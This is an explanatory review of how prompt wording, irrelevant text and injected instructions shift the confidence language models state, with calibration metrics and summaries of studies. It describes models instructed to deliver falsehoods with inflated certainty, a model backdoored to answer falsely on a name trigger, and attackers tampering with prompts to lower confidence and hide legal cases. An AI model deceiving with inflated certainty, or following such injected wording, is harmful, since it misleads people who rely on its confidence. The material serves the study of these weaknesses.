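# How prompt framing and injected instructions change the confidence language models state

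## Stated confidence, token confidence and what counts as steering

A language model that answers a question can also state how likely that answer is to be right, as a percentage, a score out of ten or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, or stated confidence. Developers use it to decide which answers to show, and for many commercial models it is the only confidence signal that outsiders can get. Wording that has no bearing on the answer can easily raise or lower the stated confidence. That wording may come from the user, the company running the system, or a stranger who planted it in a web page the model reads.

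Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, measured this kind of disturbance while holding the model's reasoning fixed. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, write out its reasoning on problems from the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark. They cut the last 64 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) from each piece of reasoning and asked the model to rate its confidence in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the request with the same reasoning but put passages of Shakespeare before the problem. The model chose the top class in 62.0% of cases with nothing added, 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. In one problem, which asks how many positive divisors 196 has, the reasoning had already reached nine before the cut, and the Shakespeare has no bearing on whether that answer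 is correct.

The apparent size of this effect depends on the scale. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead of a class, the model mostly chose 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% with no added text to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens. Confidence rose on both scales, but a rise of 28 percentage points on the scale of phrases corresponds to a few cases in a hundred moving up by about one point on the numeric scale.

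### Two ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers obtain verbalized confidence by asking the model for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt that asks for a guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right, so the model gives both in one reply. Other researchers ask for the confidence separately. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed each model the question and the answer it had already given, and only then asked for a confidence class. Asking separately lets an experimenter reword the confidence request without giving the model a chance to change its answer.

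Token confidence needs no request. At every step a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and anyone with access to those probabilities can compute how strongly the model favoured the answer it gave. For a multiple-choice question the natural measure is the probability of the chosen option. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, take the model's raw scores (logits) $z_1,\dots,z_K$ for the $K$ option letters and convert them into probabilities that sum to one:

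$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The token confidence is $p_k$ for the letter the model picked.

A free-form answer usually runs over several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities punishes length: ten tokens at 0.9 each have a product of only 0.35. The usual remedy is the geometric mean. For an answer with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ after a prompt $x$,

$$c_{\text{tok}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{T} p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})\right)$$

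Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 have a product of 0.432 and a geometric mean of 0.76. The geometric mean is a length-normalized score that measures how readily the model produces those particular words in that order. It can differ from the chance that the answer is right, and it depends on the scoring context, which is the text that precedes the answer when the researcher reads the probabilities.

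P(True) combines the two approaches. The researcher shows the model its own answer, has it choose between "A" for true and "B" for false, and records the probability of "A". Like the geometric mean, this score comes from token probabilities, but it uses the tokens of a verdict on the answer rather than those of the answer itself. Tran (2026) credits the method to Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran computed P(True), verbalized confidence and the length-normalized score on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept talking, verbalized confidence fell, the length-normalized score often rose, and P(True) hardly moved unless the user put forward a wrong answer. It therefore means little to say that a model became more confident without saying which measure rose.

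Stated and token confidence can be meaningfully compared only if both scores and the label "correct" or "incorrect" refer to the same answer to the same question, a rule that Kim and Kang make explicit. The divergence is the difference between the two scores for that answer. A large divergence doesn't by itself show that the stated confidence is wrong, because token probabilities are often miscalibrated too. Zhang and colleagues treat token probabilities as a second channel for comparison and don't claim that they are the true uncertainty.

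### The conditions for steering

Confidence steering, in the strict sense, requires that

1. the model gives the same answer before and after the change of prompt;
2. the changed or added text carries no evidence about whether that answer is correct;
3. the confidence moves.

The Shakespeare experiment meets all of these conditions, but many similar experiments do not. Zhang and colleagues put irrelevant sentences, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy", in front of classification questions. Mean stated confidence across three models and eight tasks rose from 8.43 to 8.65 out of 10. The added sentences were not evidence for any answer. But the models answered the questions anew each time, and the average includes their confidence in changed answers, so part of the rise may come from questions where the added sentence changed the answer.

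The requirement that confidence moves also needs a baseline, because a second request can shift the number on its own. In Tran's conversations, verbalized confidence fell even when the user only asked for the answer again and accuracy stayed flat. Comparing the first answer with the answer after a persuasive second message therefore mixes the effect of the persuasion with the effect of a longer conversation. An experimenter needs a neutral second message to tell them apart.

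### Evidence and framing

Of the conditions, the absence of evidence takes the most judgement, because some movement is exactly what one would want. Suppose an experienced chemist reads the model's answer to a chemistry question and agrees with it. Bayes' rule tells how much that should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

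In an invented example, the model starts at 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the chemist endorses right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time. Her agreement multiplies the odds by three, to 12 to 1, so confidence should rise to 0.92. If an operator instead writes "sound completely certain" at the top of every prompt, the line appears whether the answer is right or wrong, so the last fraction in the formula equals one and confidence should stay at 0.80. (Bayesian measures of deference to users rest on the same kind of comparison.) A bare claim that some unnamed professor agrees falls between these cases. It is evidence if such claims are usually true, but not if anyone can type them.

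*LLM Microscope* (2025) states the corresponding norm for documents in a prompt: correct and relevant context should raise confidence, while irrelevant context should leave it about where it was with no context at all. The norm is easy to accept and harder to test, since real documents differ in many ways at once. One good design changes only the description of the source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) asks models for numerical estimates after showing them a high or a low number, the anchor. In one version the number comes from an unrelated random-number generator; in the other, the identical number comes from a "reliable reference source". An anchoring index measures the pull:

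$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}})-\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{high}})-\ln(\text{anchor}_{\text{low}})}$$

The index is 0 if the model ignores the anchor and 1 if its estimates move in full proportion to it. The index for the reference source minus the index for the random number measures how well the model distinguishes a source worth heeding from noise. The experiment concerns estimates, but swapping the anchor's source in the same way would work for confidence.

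Even a number with nothing to support it can be worth following if the model has no other information. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of exactly 0 for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions, and of 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The high values could show severe bias, or they could show the model using the only information in the prompt about an invented quantity. The paper gives both readings equal weight. Whether a piece of text counts as framing depends partly on what the model knows without it, which is a reason to prefer test questions that the model can answer on its own.

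Placebo clues can also separate the effect of information from that of filler. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, a different team, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), had models guess a secret city from a growing list of clues and sometimes replaced the next clue with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." Across four models, P(True) rose by an average of 14.07 percentage points after a real clue and 5.64 after an empty exchange. For Qwen2.5-72B, the empty exchange raised it by 14.61 points. In a second game, with yes-or-no clues, empty exchanges lowered P(True) by an average of 3.91 points, so more text does not always raise confidence. Because the models could revise their guess at each turn, these figures don't show how much of the response to filler occurred on unchanged answers.

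A model ordered to sound certain may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models to rate each answer for belief, meaning how likely it is to be factually correct, and for commitment, meaning how firmly the model could defend it against a challenge. Instructions about delivery could easily raise commitment to deceptive answers, with smaller and less consistent changes in belief. A single confidence score may mix the two, in which case an order to sound certain can raise the score by raising commitment. The experiments concern deceptive answers, many of which the models were asked to make false, so belief and commitment may differ less when models answer honestly. Commitment still matters to readers, because in 78% of paired comparisons human judges said they would be more likely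 to follow the deceptive answer to which the model had reported more commitment.

### One answer, then a hundred

In this invented example, a model answers a question with a stated confidence of 0.80 and a token confidence of 0.62. Someone then adds a sentence containing no evidence to the prompt. The model gives the same answer, but its stated confidence rises to 0.95 and its token confidence to 0.64.

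| | Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | +1.56 |
| Token confidence | 0.62 | 0.64 | +0.02 | +0.09 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. We use them because equal steps in probability are not equal steps in evidence. Going from 0.50 to 0.65 adds 0.62 in log-odds, while going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 1.56, though both add 0.15 in probability. The second step raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. To justify that increase, the added sentence would have to be 4.75 times as likely to appear beside a right answer as beside a wrong one, but the chemist's endorsement above justified only a threefold increase in the odds. The token odds grew by a factor of 1.09, and the gap between stated and token confidence widened from 0.18 to 0.31.

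Nothing in the example so far shows that 0.95 is too high. A single answer is right or wrong, and judging a probability takes many of them. Two properties matter. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that are correct; its common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number $n_b$ of answers in it:

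$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability of the score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. If $R$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

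A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than a coin at telling right from wrong, and 1 means perfect separation.

If the invented model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states 0.80 every time, all the answers share a bin and ECE is |0.70 − 0.80| = 0.10. If adding the empty sentence raises every stated confidence to 0.95, ECE becomes 0.25. AUROC stays at 0.5, since every right answer ties with every wrong one. AUROC would also stay the same for a model with more varied scores if the added sentence kept them in order, because, as Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, rescaling that preserves the ranking doesn't affect AUROC. A sentence that raised both 0.80 and 0.90 to 0.95 could change AUROC, because it would erase a distinction the model had been making. Stated confidence often separates right answers from wrong ones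 only weakly. Kumaran tested four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence classes, against 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option.

So a study that reports only AUROC can miss a large uniform shift, even though the shift can change what a program does with the scores. Suppose a program acts on an answer only when stated confidence is at least 0.90. Before the added sentence, it acts on none of the 100 answers. Afterwards, it acts on all of them, including the 30 wrong ones. A shift from 0.91 to 0.99 is larger in log-odds but would change nothing at this threshold.

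Models also use confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues told models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied. The rate of abstention varied with both confidence and the threshold. Even when the prompt named no threshold, the models behaved as if they had one, and their stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline after accounting for token confidence.

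### The selection problem

The arithmetic above assumed that the model kept all 100 answers. In a real experiment, changing the prompt makes the model switch some answers, and these are rarely a random sample. The next example is also invented.

| Questions | Number | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer switches | 20 | 0.55 | excluded |
| Answer stays | 80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
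| All | 100 | 0.75 | |

A researcher who wants to measure only unchanged answers might drop the 20 switched questions from the second average but forget to drop them from the first. Confidence then appears to rise by 0.09, from 0.75 to 0.84. On the 80 questions where the answer stayed the same, confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, so the answer-unchanged shift is 0.04. The other 0.05 is the difference between the average for those 80 questions and the average for all 100 before the prompt changed.

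The example assumes that low-confidence answers are the ones that switch, and several studies support this. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), models lost 38.1% of their correct answers when confidence was low, and 18.5% when it was high, after questions were reworded without changing their meaning. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that answers with lower initial confidence changed sooner under repeated persuasion. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found a weaker link, with initial confidence predicting which answers would flip under peer pressure at a median AUROC of only 0.62, where chance is 0.5. The bias from a mismatched comparison should therefore usually inflate the apparent rise, but by an amount that varies with the model and the kind of pressure.

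Keeping all the questions in both averages avoids the mismatch, but the second average then includes confidence in new answers. *The Civilization Framework* (2026), a study of communication between systems of AI agents, recorded agents' answers, then gave them an incorrect claim and asked again. When the agents had little means of checking the claim, stated confidence rose by 29.2 points out of 100 on the 81 questions where the answer changed and by 10.6 points on the 128 where it did not. The average rise across all the questions was 17.8 points, about 68% more than the rise on unchanged answers. The result is exploratory, and an agent that can't check a claim has some reason to take it into account. Still, the split shows how much the questions with changed answers can add to the average rise in confidence.

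Pooling can also mislead when confidence falls. When a user in Tran's experiments argued for a wrong answer, P(True) fell by about 0.26 on average, but it fell by 0.85 on the questions where the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Most of the apparent loss of confidence may therefore be low confidence in the replacement answer.

Matching is also limited because it keeps only the 80 questions whose answers the prompt did not change, and the shift on those may not resemble the shift the other 20 would have shown had their answers stayed the same. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the answer, putting it in the prompt and varying only the surrounding text, as Rodionov and colleagues did with truncated reasoning. Giving a model its own answer back seems to affect the measurement little. When Kim and Kang did so with five models and four sets of questions, average stated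 confidence moved by at most 0.022 for any model on any set.

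## Tests that tell the model how sure to sound

The simplest way to change a model's stated confidence is to ask for a different one. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *SteerConf* to get better calibrated scores from overconfident models. They wrote five versions of a prompt that asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The vanilla version explains only that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. The cautious version adds that the model is making important decisions and should "avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The very cautious version also tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The confident version warns instead against giving right answers low confidence, and the very confident version also asks for high confidence on almost all answers.

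The researchers tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using seven benchmarks. For GPT-3.5 answering without step-by-step reasoning, they report how many points out of 100 each instruction moved mean confidence from its level under the vanilla prompt.

| Benchmark | Very cautious | Cautious | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports understanding | −14.66 | −0.83 | −0.47 | +1.71 |
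| Business ethics | −20.49 | −0.04 | −1.79 | +2.05 |
| Professional law | −17.74 | −1.59 | −1.33 | +3.26 |
| Object Counting | −16.93 | −0.13 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | −16.94 | −0.99 | −1.02 | +1.41 |
| Date understanding | −25.33 | −1.22 | −1.44 | −0.69 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −25.98 | −1.02 | −1.58 | +5.36 |

Only the very cautious prompt had a large effect. The very confident prompt probably couldn't raise scores much because GPT-3.5 already gave scores near the top of the scale. The two mild prompts ask for opposite things, yet both lowered mean confidence on every benchmark by about the same small amount. Both contain the sentence about making important decisions, which may have outweighed the rest, though nobody tested that sentence alone. The line that dictated what scores to give clearly changed them, but a model can follow such a line without reconsidering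 its answers.

The model also answered every question again at each level, so the table mixes changes in confidence in the same answer with changes of answer. New answers are unlikely to explain all of the drop in confidence at the very cautious level. If a third of GPT-3.5's GSM8K answers had changed, confidence in those would have had to fall by an average of 78 points to produce the full 26-point drop. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to steering, but the study doesn't report how much confidence changed when the answer stayed the same.

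### Why lower numbers look better calibrated

On Object Counting, GPT-3.5 with the vanilla prompt stated 100% confidence in answers that were right about half the time. With the very cautious prompt, the answers it still rated 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those it rated 10% were right about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report a 29% rise in AUROC and a 16% fall in ECE.

The fall in ECE is the less impressive of these. Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin. Then each gap between confidence and accuracy is positive, the absolute values drop out of the formula, and

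$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)=\bar c-\bar a,$$

where $\bar c$ is mean confidence and $\bar a$ is accuracy. Taking $d$ off every score lowers ECE by exactly $d$, as long as accuracy stays put and no bin becomes underconfident. GPT-3.5's ECE on GSM8K was 0.626 with the vanilla prompt, and the very cautious prompt lowered mean confidence by 0.26. Under those assumptions, ECE would drop to about 0.37 even if the model had marked down every answer blindly. In the extreme case, a model that is right half the time could state 50% for everything and have an ECE of zero, while giving its user no help in deciding which answers to trust.

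Lowering every confidence score by the same amount keeps the scores in order, so it can't explain the rise in AUROC. With the vanilla prompt, GPT-3.5's AUROC on Object Counting was about 0.50, the same as a model would get by stating 100% confidence every time. When told to give low confidence on almost everything, the model had to choose which few answers would keep a high score, and on this benchmark the answers it chose were more likely to be correct. However, the two AUROCs describe different sets of answers, which limits how well they can be compared.

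### Turning steerability into a better score

Zhou and colleagues don't rely on any single instruction. They put each question to the model with all five prompts and combine the replies, on the theory that a model with good grounds for an answer will keep both the answer and the score steady under pressure. Let $c_1,\dots,c_5$ be the five confidences, $\mu_c$ their mean and $\sigma_c$ their standard deviation, and let $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ be the share of the five replies that give the most common answer. The combined confidence is

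$$c=\mu_c\cdot\kappa_{\text{ans}}\cdot\kappa_{\text{conf}},\qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_c/\mu_c}$$

In an invented example, five answers have confidences of 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00, and four of the answers agree. The mean confidence is 0.88, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the confidence consistency is 0.86, so the combined score is 0.88 × 0.80 × 0.86, or about 0.61.

Averaged over the seven benchmarks, without step-by-step reasoning, the combined score cut ECE from 0.418 to 0.207 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.162 for GPT-4. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.811. Some of the improvement in ECE again comes from lowering confidence across the board. Neither consistency term can exceed one, so the combined score cannot exceed the mean of the five stated confidences. This suits an overconfident model but can hurt one that needs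 no correction. On business ethics, for example, the method raised the ECE of GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning from 0.061 to 0.093.

How much of the rest comes from steering, and how much from asking five times? The researchers also tested a rival method that sends one unchanged prompt five times and scores the agreement. On five benchmarks with step-by-step reasoning, the results were:

| | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | Llama 3 AUROC |
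|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Same prompt five times | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.652 |
| Five steered prompts | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.745 |

For GPT-3.5, repetition alone produced most of the improvement in discrimination, and steering mainly improved calibration. For Llama 3, steering produced about half of the improvement in discrimination. The two methods also combine their replies by different rules, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

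The original method chooses its final answer by mapping the combined score back onto the five levels, which lowers accuracy. GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning fell from 64.9% correct to 61.4%. A variant that takes the majority answer reached 66.8% with almost the same ECE (0.129 against 0.126), so there seems to be little reason to use the original selection step.

In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) used the method as a baseline on three 7-billion-parameter models. They object that it treats expressed confidence as a proxy for correctness. The objection has some force, since a model can give the same wrong answer under all five prompts. Their alternative trains a small network to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, and they report that it halves ECE on average. It needs access to those activations, which users of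 closed models don't have.

People with other aims can steer a model's stated confidence in the same way. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, report that a user who wants a different confidence score can get one by prompting for it. They are more concerned with outsiders who secretly tamper with a prompt, mostly by using automated searches to find damaging wording. Pushing a model towards caution can also cause harm. In one of their scenarios, a lawyer reads only the past cases that a model marks as relevant with high confidence, so an attacker who lowers the scores can keep the lawyer from seeing a case.

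### Asking for belief and commitment separately

Telling a model to sound sure may raise its reported commitment to defending an answer without raising its belief that the answer is true. Asad and colleagues collected scores for both commitment and belief from three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) under five system prompts.

| Condition | Content the prompt requests | Delivery the prompt requests |
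|---|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer, reached step by step | None specified |
| Persuasive | The answer the model believes is factually correct | As confident and persuasive as possible |
| Plain falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Plain, without added emphasis |
| Credible falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Honest in appearance |
| Inflated falsehood | A factually incorrect answer | Honest in appearance, with maximum certainty and the highest confidence category the model can justify |

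The model answers the two confidence questions after giving its main answer, in the same reply. The questions are worded identically in every condition. Each offers ten categories, which the researchers convert to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. The belief scale starts at "Almost certainly incorrect" and the commitment scale at "Barely defensible". For the commitment question, the researchers tell the model to judge how coherent, persuasive and consistent its reasoning was, and to ignore truth.

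The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime has 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead. Another 334 items, about known facts and disinformation, came from MASK. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read each answer with its reasoning and flagged the deceptive ones. Its flags had 94% precision and 89% recall against the majority judgement of human annotators. Three other judge models agreed with it on 70% to 82% of a larger sample, so the split between deceptive and honest answers is approximate.

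### Persuasive delivery of an honest answer

The comparison between the neutral and persuasive prompts is the most direct test of confidence steering, because neither prompt asks for a falsehood. The persuasive prompt, which tells the model to be as confident and persuasive as possible, raised Qwen's commitment by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three benchmarks. It also raised Qwen's belief by 0.05 on ThoughtCrime and 0.09 on the other two. GPT-OSS and GLM reported nearly the same confidence under both prompts, with mean commitment changing by no more than 0.04 in either direction.

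Asad and colleagues matched these results by question but didn't check whether the answers were identical. The prompts also differ in more than delivery, since only the persuasive one asks for the answer the model believes is correct. On DeceptionBench and MASK, that request could have produced truer answers, which would justify a rise in belief. But the rate of deceptive answers barely changed, which counts against this explanation.

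ThoughtCrime comes closest to keeping the answer fixed. It offers two options, and the monitor flagged at most 1% of any model's answers under either prompt, so most choices probably stayed the same. On this test, Qwen's commitment rose about twice as much as its belief. Even this rise in commitment may not be a distortion, because a prompt that asks for a persuasive case may produce a better argument, and a model that then reports a more defensible answer has answered the commitment question correctly.

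Persuasive delivery also raised Qwen's commitment to both honest and deceptive answers. On MASK, commitment rose by 0.112 where the monitor had flagged neither answer and by 0.105 where it had flagged both. On DeceptionBench, it rose by 0.077 and 0.166, respectively.

### When the prompt asks for a falsehood

Moving from the neutral prompt to the plain falsehood prompt cut Qwen's belief on ThoughtCrime by 0.813 and its commitment by 0.537. These drops don't count as steering, because the model had to give a different, wrong answer, and an accurate report would show low belief in it. Comparing the falsehood prompts with one another is more informative, since the content requirement is the same in each.

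Asking the model to make its falsehood look honest raised commitment in eight of nine model-benchmark pairs, while mean belief changed by at most 0.03. These figures cover only questions where the monitor flagged the answer under both prompts. On ThoughtCrime, two flagged answers to the same dilemma are very probably the same wrong option, so the comparison there nearly holds the answer fixed. Commitment on that benchmark rose by 0.247 for GPT-OSS and 0.141 for Qwen, and fell by 0.024 for GLM.

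The inflated falsehood prompt adds the order to express maximum certainty. Its effect on commitment was larger for Qwen and more consistent across models. These are the mean scores for deceptive answers under the credible and inflated prompts:

| Benchmark and model | Commitment, credible | Commitment, inflated | Belief, credible | Belief, inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime, Qwen | 0.438 | 0.850 | 0.073 | 0.054 |
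| ThoughtCrime, GPT-OSS | 0.458 | 0.655 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| ThoughtCrime, GLM | 0.444 | 0.645 | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| DeceptionBench, Qwen | 0.418 | 0.733 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS | 0.424 | 0.602 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| DeceptionBench, GLM | 0.512 | 0.649 | 0.115 | 0.080 |
| MASK, Qwen | 0.436 | 0.700 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| MASK, GPT-OSS | 0.521 | 0.670 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| MASK, GLM | 0.380 | 0.591 | 0.087 | 0.114 |

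Each column averages only the answers the monitor flagged in that condition, so the columns cover different sets of questions. This seems to matter little. Compared with the neutral answer to the same question, Qwen's commitment on ThoughtCrime was 0.347 lower with the credible prompt and 0.032 higher with the inflated one. That puts the difference between the two prompts at 0.38, compared with 0.41 in the table.

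Belief stayed near the bottom of its scale, although it had plenty of room to rise. The experiment's wording may have helped keep it there. The inflated prompt tells the model to report the highest "confidence category" it can justify, and the reply format labels commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence". A model could reasonably apply the order only to the first field. It would also be hard to justify a high belief in an answer that the same prompt told the model to get wrong. The researchers didn't combine the maximum-certainty order with a request for a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order would raise belief in an honest answer.

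### The same answer without the instruction

A model told to write a falsehood might report low belief in it only because the instruction is still in its context. Asad and colleagues therefore showed each model the question and its own finished answer in a fresh context, without the instruction, the reasoning or the earlier scores, and asked it again how strongly it believed the answer. Honest answers from the neutral condition served as a baseline. Re-scoring them changed mean belief by no more than about 0.07 for Qwen and GLM.

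For deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS gave almost the same belief as before, between 0.050 and 0.054, while GLM's rose by 0.08 to 0.15. On the other two benchmarks, belief in requested falsehoods mostly rose by 0.06 to 0.16 but stayed low, between 0.07 and 0.27. The low scores therefore come mainly from the answers themselves and partly from the instruction.

The instruction affected reported belief far more where the model hadn't really complied. The monitor classed some of Qwen's replies to the falsehood prompts as not deceptive, including refusals and answers that Qwen openly labelled as incorrect. Qwen's mean belief in these same replies ranged across conditions from 0.06 to 0.57 with the instruction present and from 0.47 to 0.94 without it. An instruction to be wrong is ordinarily good evidence that the answer is wrong, so there was some reason for Qwen to report lower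 belief, but it didn't adjust for the cases where that evidence didn't apply.

The re-scoring didn't include the persuasive condition or the commitment score, so commitment, the score that delivery instructions changed most, has no check of this kind.

Belief also detected unrequested deception better than commitment did. Under the neutral and persuasive prompts, low belief identified Qwen's deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.884 on DeceptionBench and 0.864 on MASK, compared with 0.732 and 0.723 for low commitment. But neither score could distinguish false answers from correct ones in a version of Qwen2.5-72B that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever a female first name appeared. Its false answers had a mean belief score of 0.866.

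### Token probabilities under the same prompts

Asad and colleagues also recorded token confidence, as the plain average of the probabilities of all $T$ tokens in a reply:

$$C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

The persuasive prompt changed this average by at most 0.015 for any model on any benchmark, even where it raised Qwen's commitment by 0.13. Switching from the credible to the inflated prompt raised commitment to deceptive answers by 0.14 to 0.41 but changed their token average by at most 0.012. Delivery instructions thus changed the confidence the models stated but barely changed the probabilities of their words.

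That average, though, covers the reasoning, the answer and the confidence reports together, often 500 tokens for Qwen and 2,000 for GLM, so a change in the few tokens that name the answer might barely affect it. The researchers therefore measured the answer tokens separately. On ThoughtCrime, the mean probability of those tokens went from 0.789 with the credible prompt to 0.767 with the inflated one for Qwen, from 0.970 to 0.965 for GPT-OSS, and from 0.940 to 0.944 for GLM. Qwen's commitment nearly doubled over the same step. The researchers could identify the answer tokens in only 62% to 100% of these replies, depending on the model and prompt, but the figures agree with the broader average.

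GPT-OSS's token confidence of 0.970 is for falsehoods in which the model reported a belief of 0.05. Its reasoning settles on which falsehood to give before it writes the answer, so the answer tokens are easy to predict. In this scoring context, high token confidence means that the answer follows from the preceding text, even if the answer is false and the model reports that it is.

Requests for falsehoods shifted the whole-reply average somewhat, but not in a consistent direction. On ThoughtCrime, the average fell for GPT-OSS and GLM and rose for Qwen. The researchers also measured P(True) during the re-scoring, and those results varied too. P(True) broadly agreed with Qwen's stated belief. For GLM, it stayed between 0.565 and 0.890 on deceptive answers for which the model's stated belief was 0.166 to 0.555, and the researchers consider it an unreliable probe for that model. They could not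 obtain P(True) for GPT-OSS.

### What commitment does to readers

Annotators preferred the deceptive answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (78%). The 95% interval is 64% to 89%, so a real preference is likely, but its size is uncertain. In each comparison, annotators saw two deceptive answers to the same prompt, without the scores, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision.

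In each pair, one answer came from the ordinary Qwen and the other from a version that Asad and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 22,000 examples of unethical choices. The answers could differ in wording, argument and content as well as in commitment, so the result doesn't show that telling a model to sound certain makes readers follow it. In a separate test on 231 answers, annotators rated how confident each one sounded, and their ratings correlated only modestly with the commitment the model had reported (r = 0.32). On average, the annotators' ratings were about one point out of ten higher than the models' own commitment scores.

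## Tests that change how the confidence question is asked

A researcher can change a model's stated confidence without telling it how cautious or confident to be. Asking for a number out of 20 instead of 100, or for a phrase instead of a number, may be enough. The format carries no evidence about the answer, so confidence should stay the same once replies are on a common scale. It often changes anyway, and not always because the answer changed. Chen, Tang and Chen (2025), in *Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs*, found that the confidence of two small open-weight models varied significantly across prompt templates while their predictions stayed the same.

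### An audit of three formats

A change of format does the most damage if it changes which answers the model is more confident in. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested for this with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model faced 500 questions from each of six sets, three of factual questions and three of mathematics problems, which makes 15,000 pairs of model and question. The researchers used three formats:

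- a whole number from 0 to 100 for confidence that the answer is correct;
- one of five labels, from CERTAIN through SOMEWHAT_UNSURE to NO_IDEA;
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

They compared the formats using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 if two formats put the answers in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The team pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and the pass mark before seeing results. Each pair of formats had to reach a correlation of at least 0.60.

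| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

All three pairs failed by a wide margin. Stated confidence was also bunched near the top of the scale, at 90 or above in 13,121 of the 15,000 replies. In 26.8% of those cases, about 3,500, the same model declined to answer the same question when it had the option.

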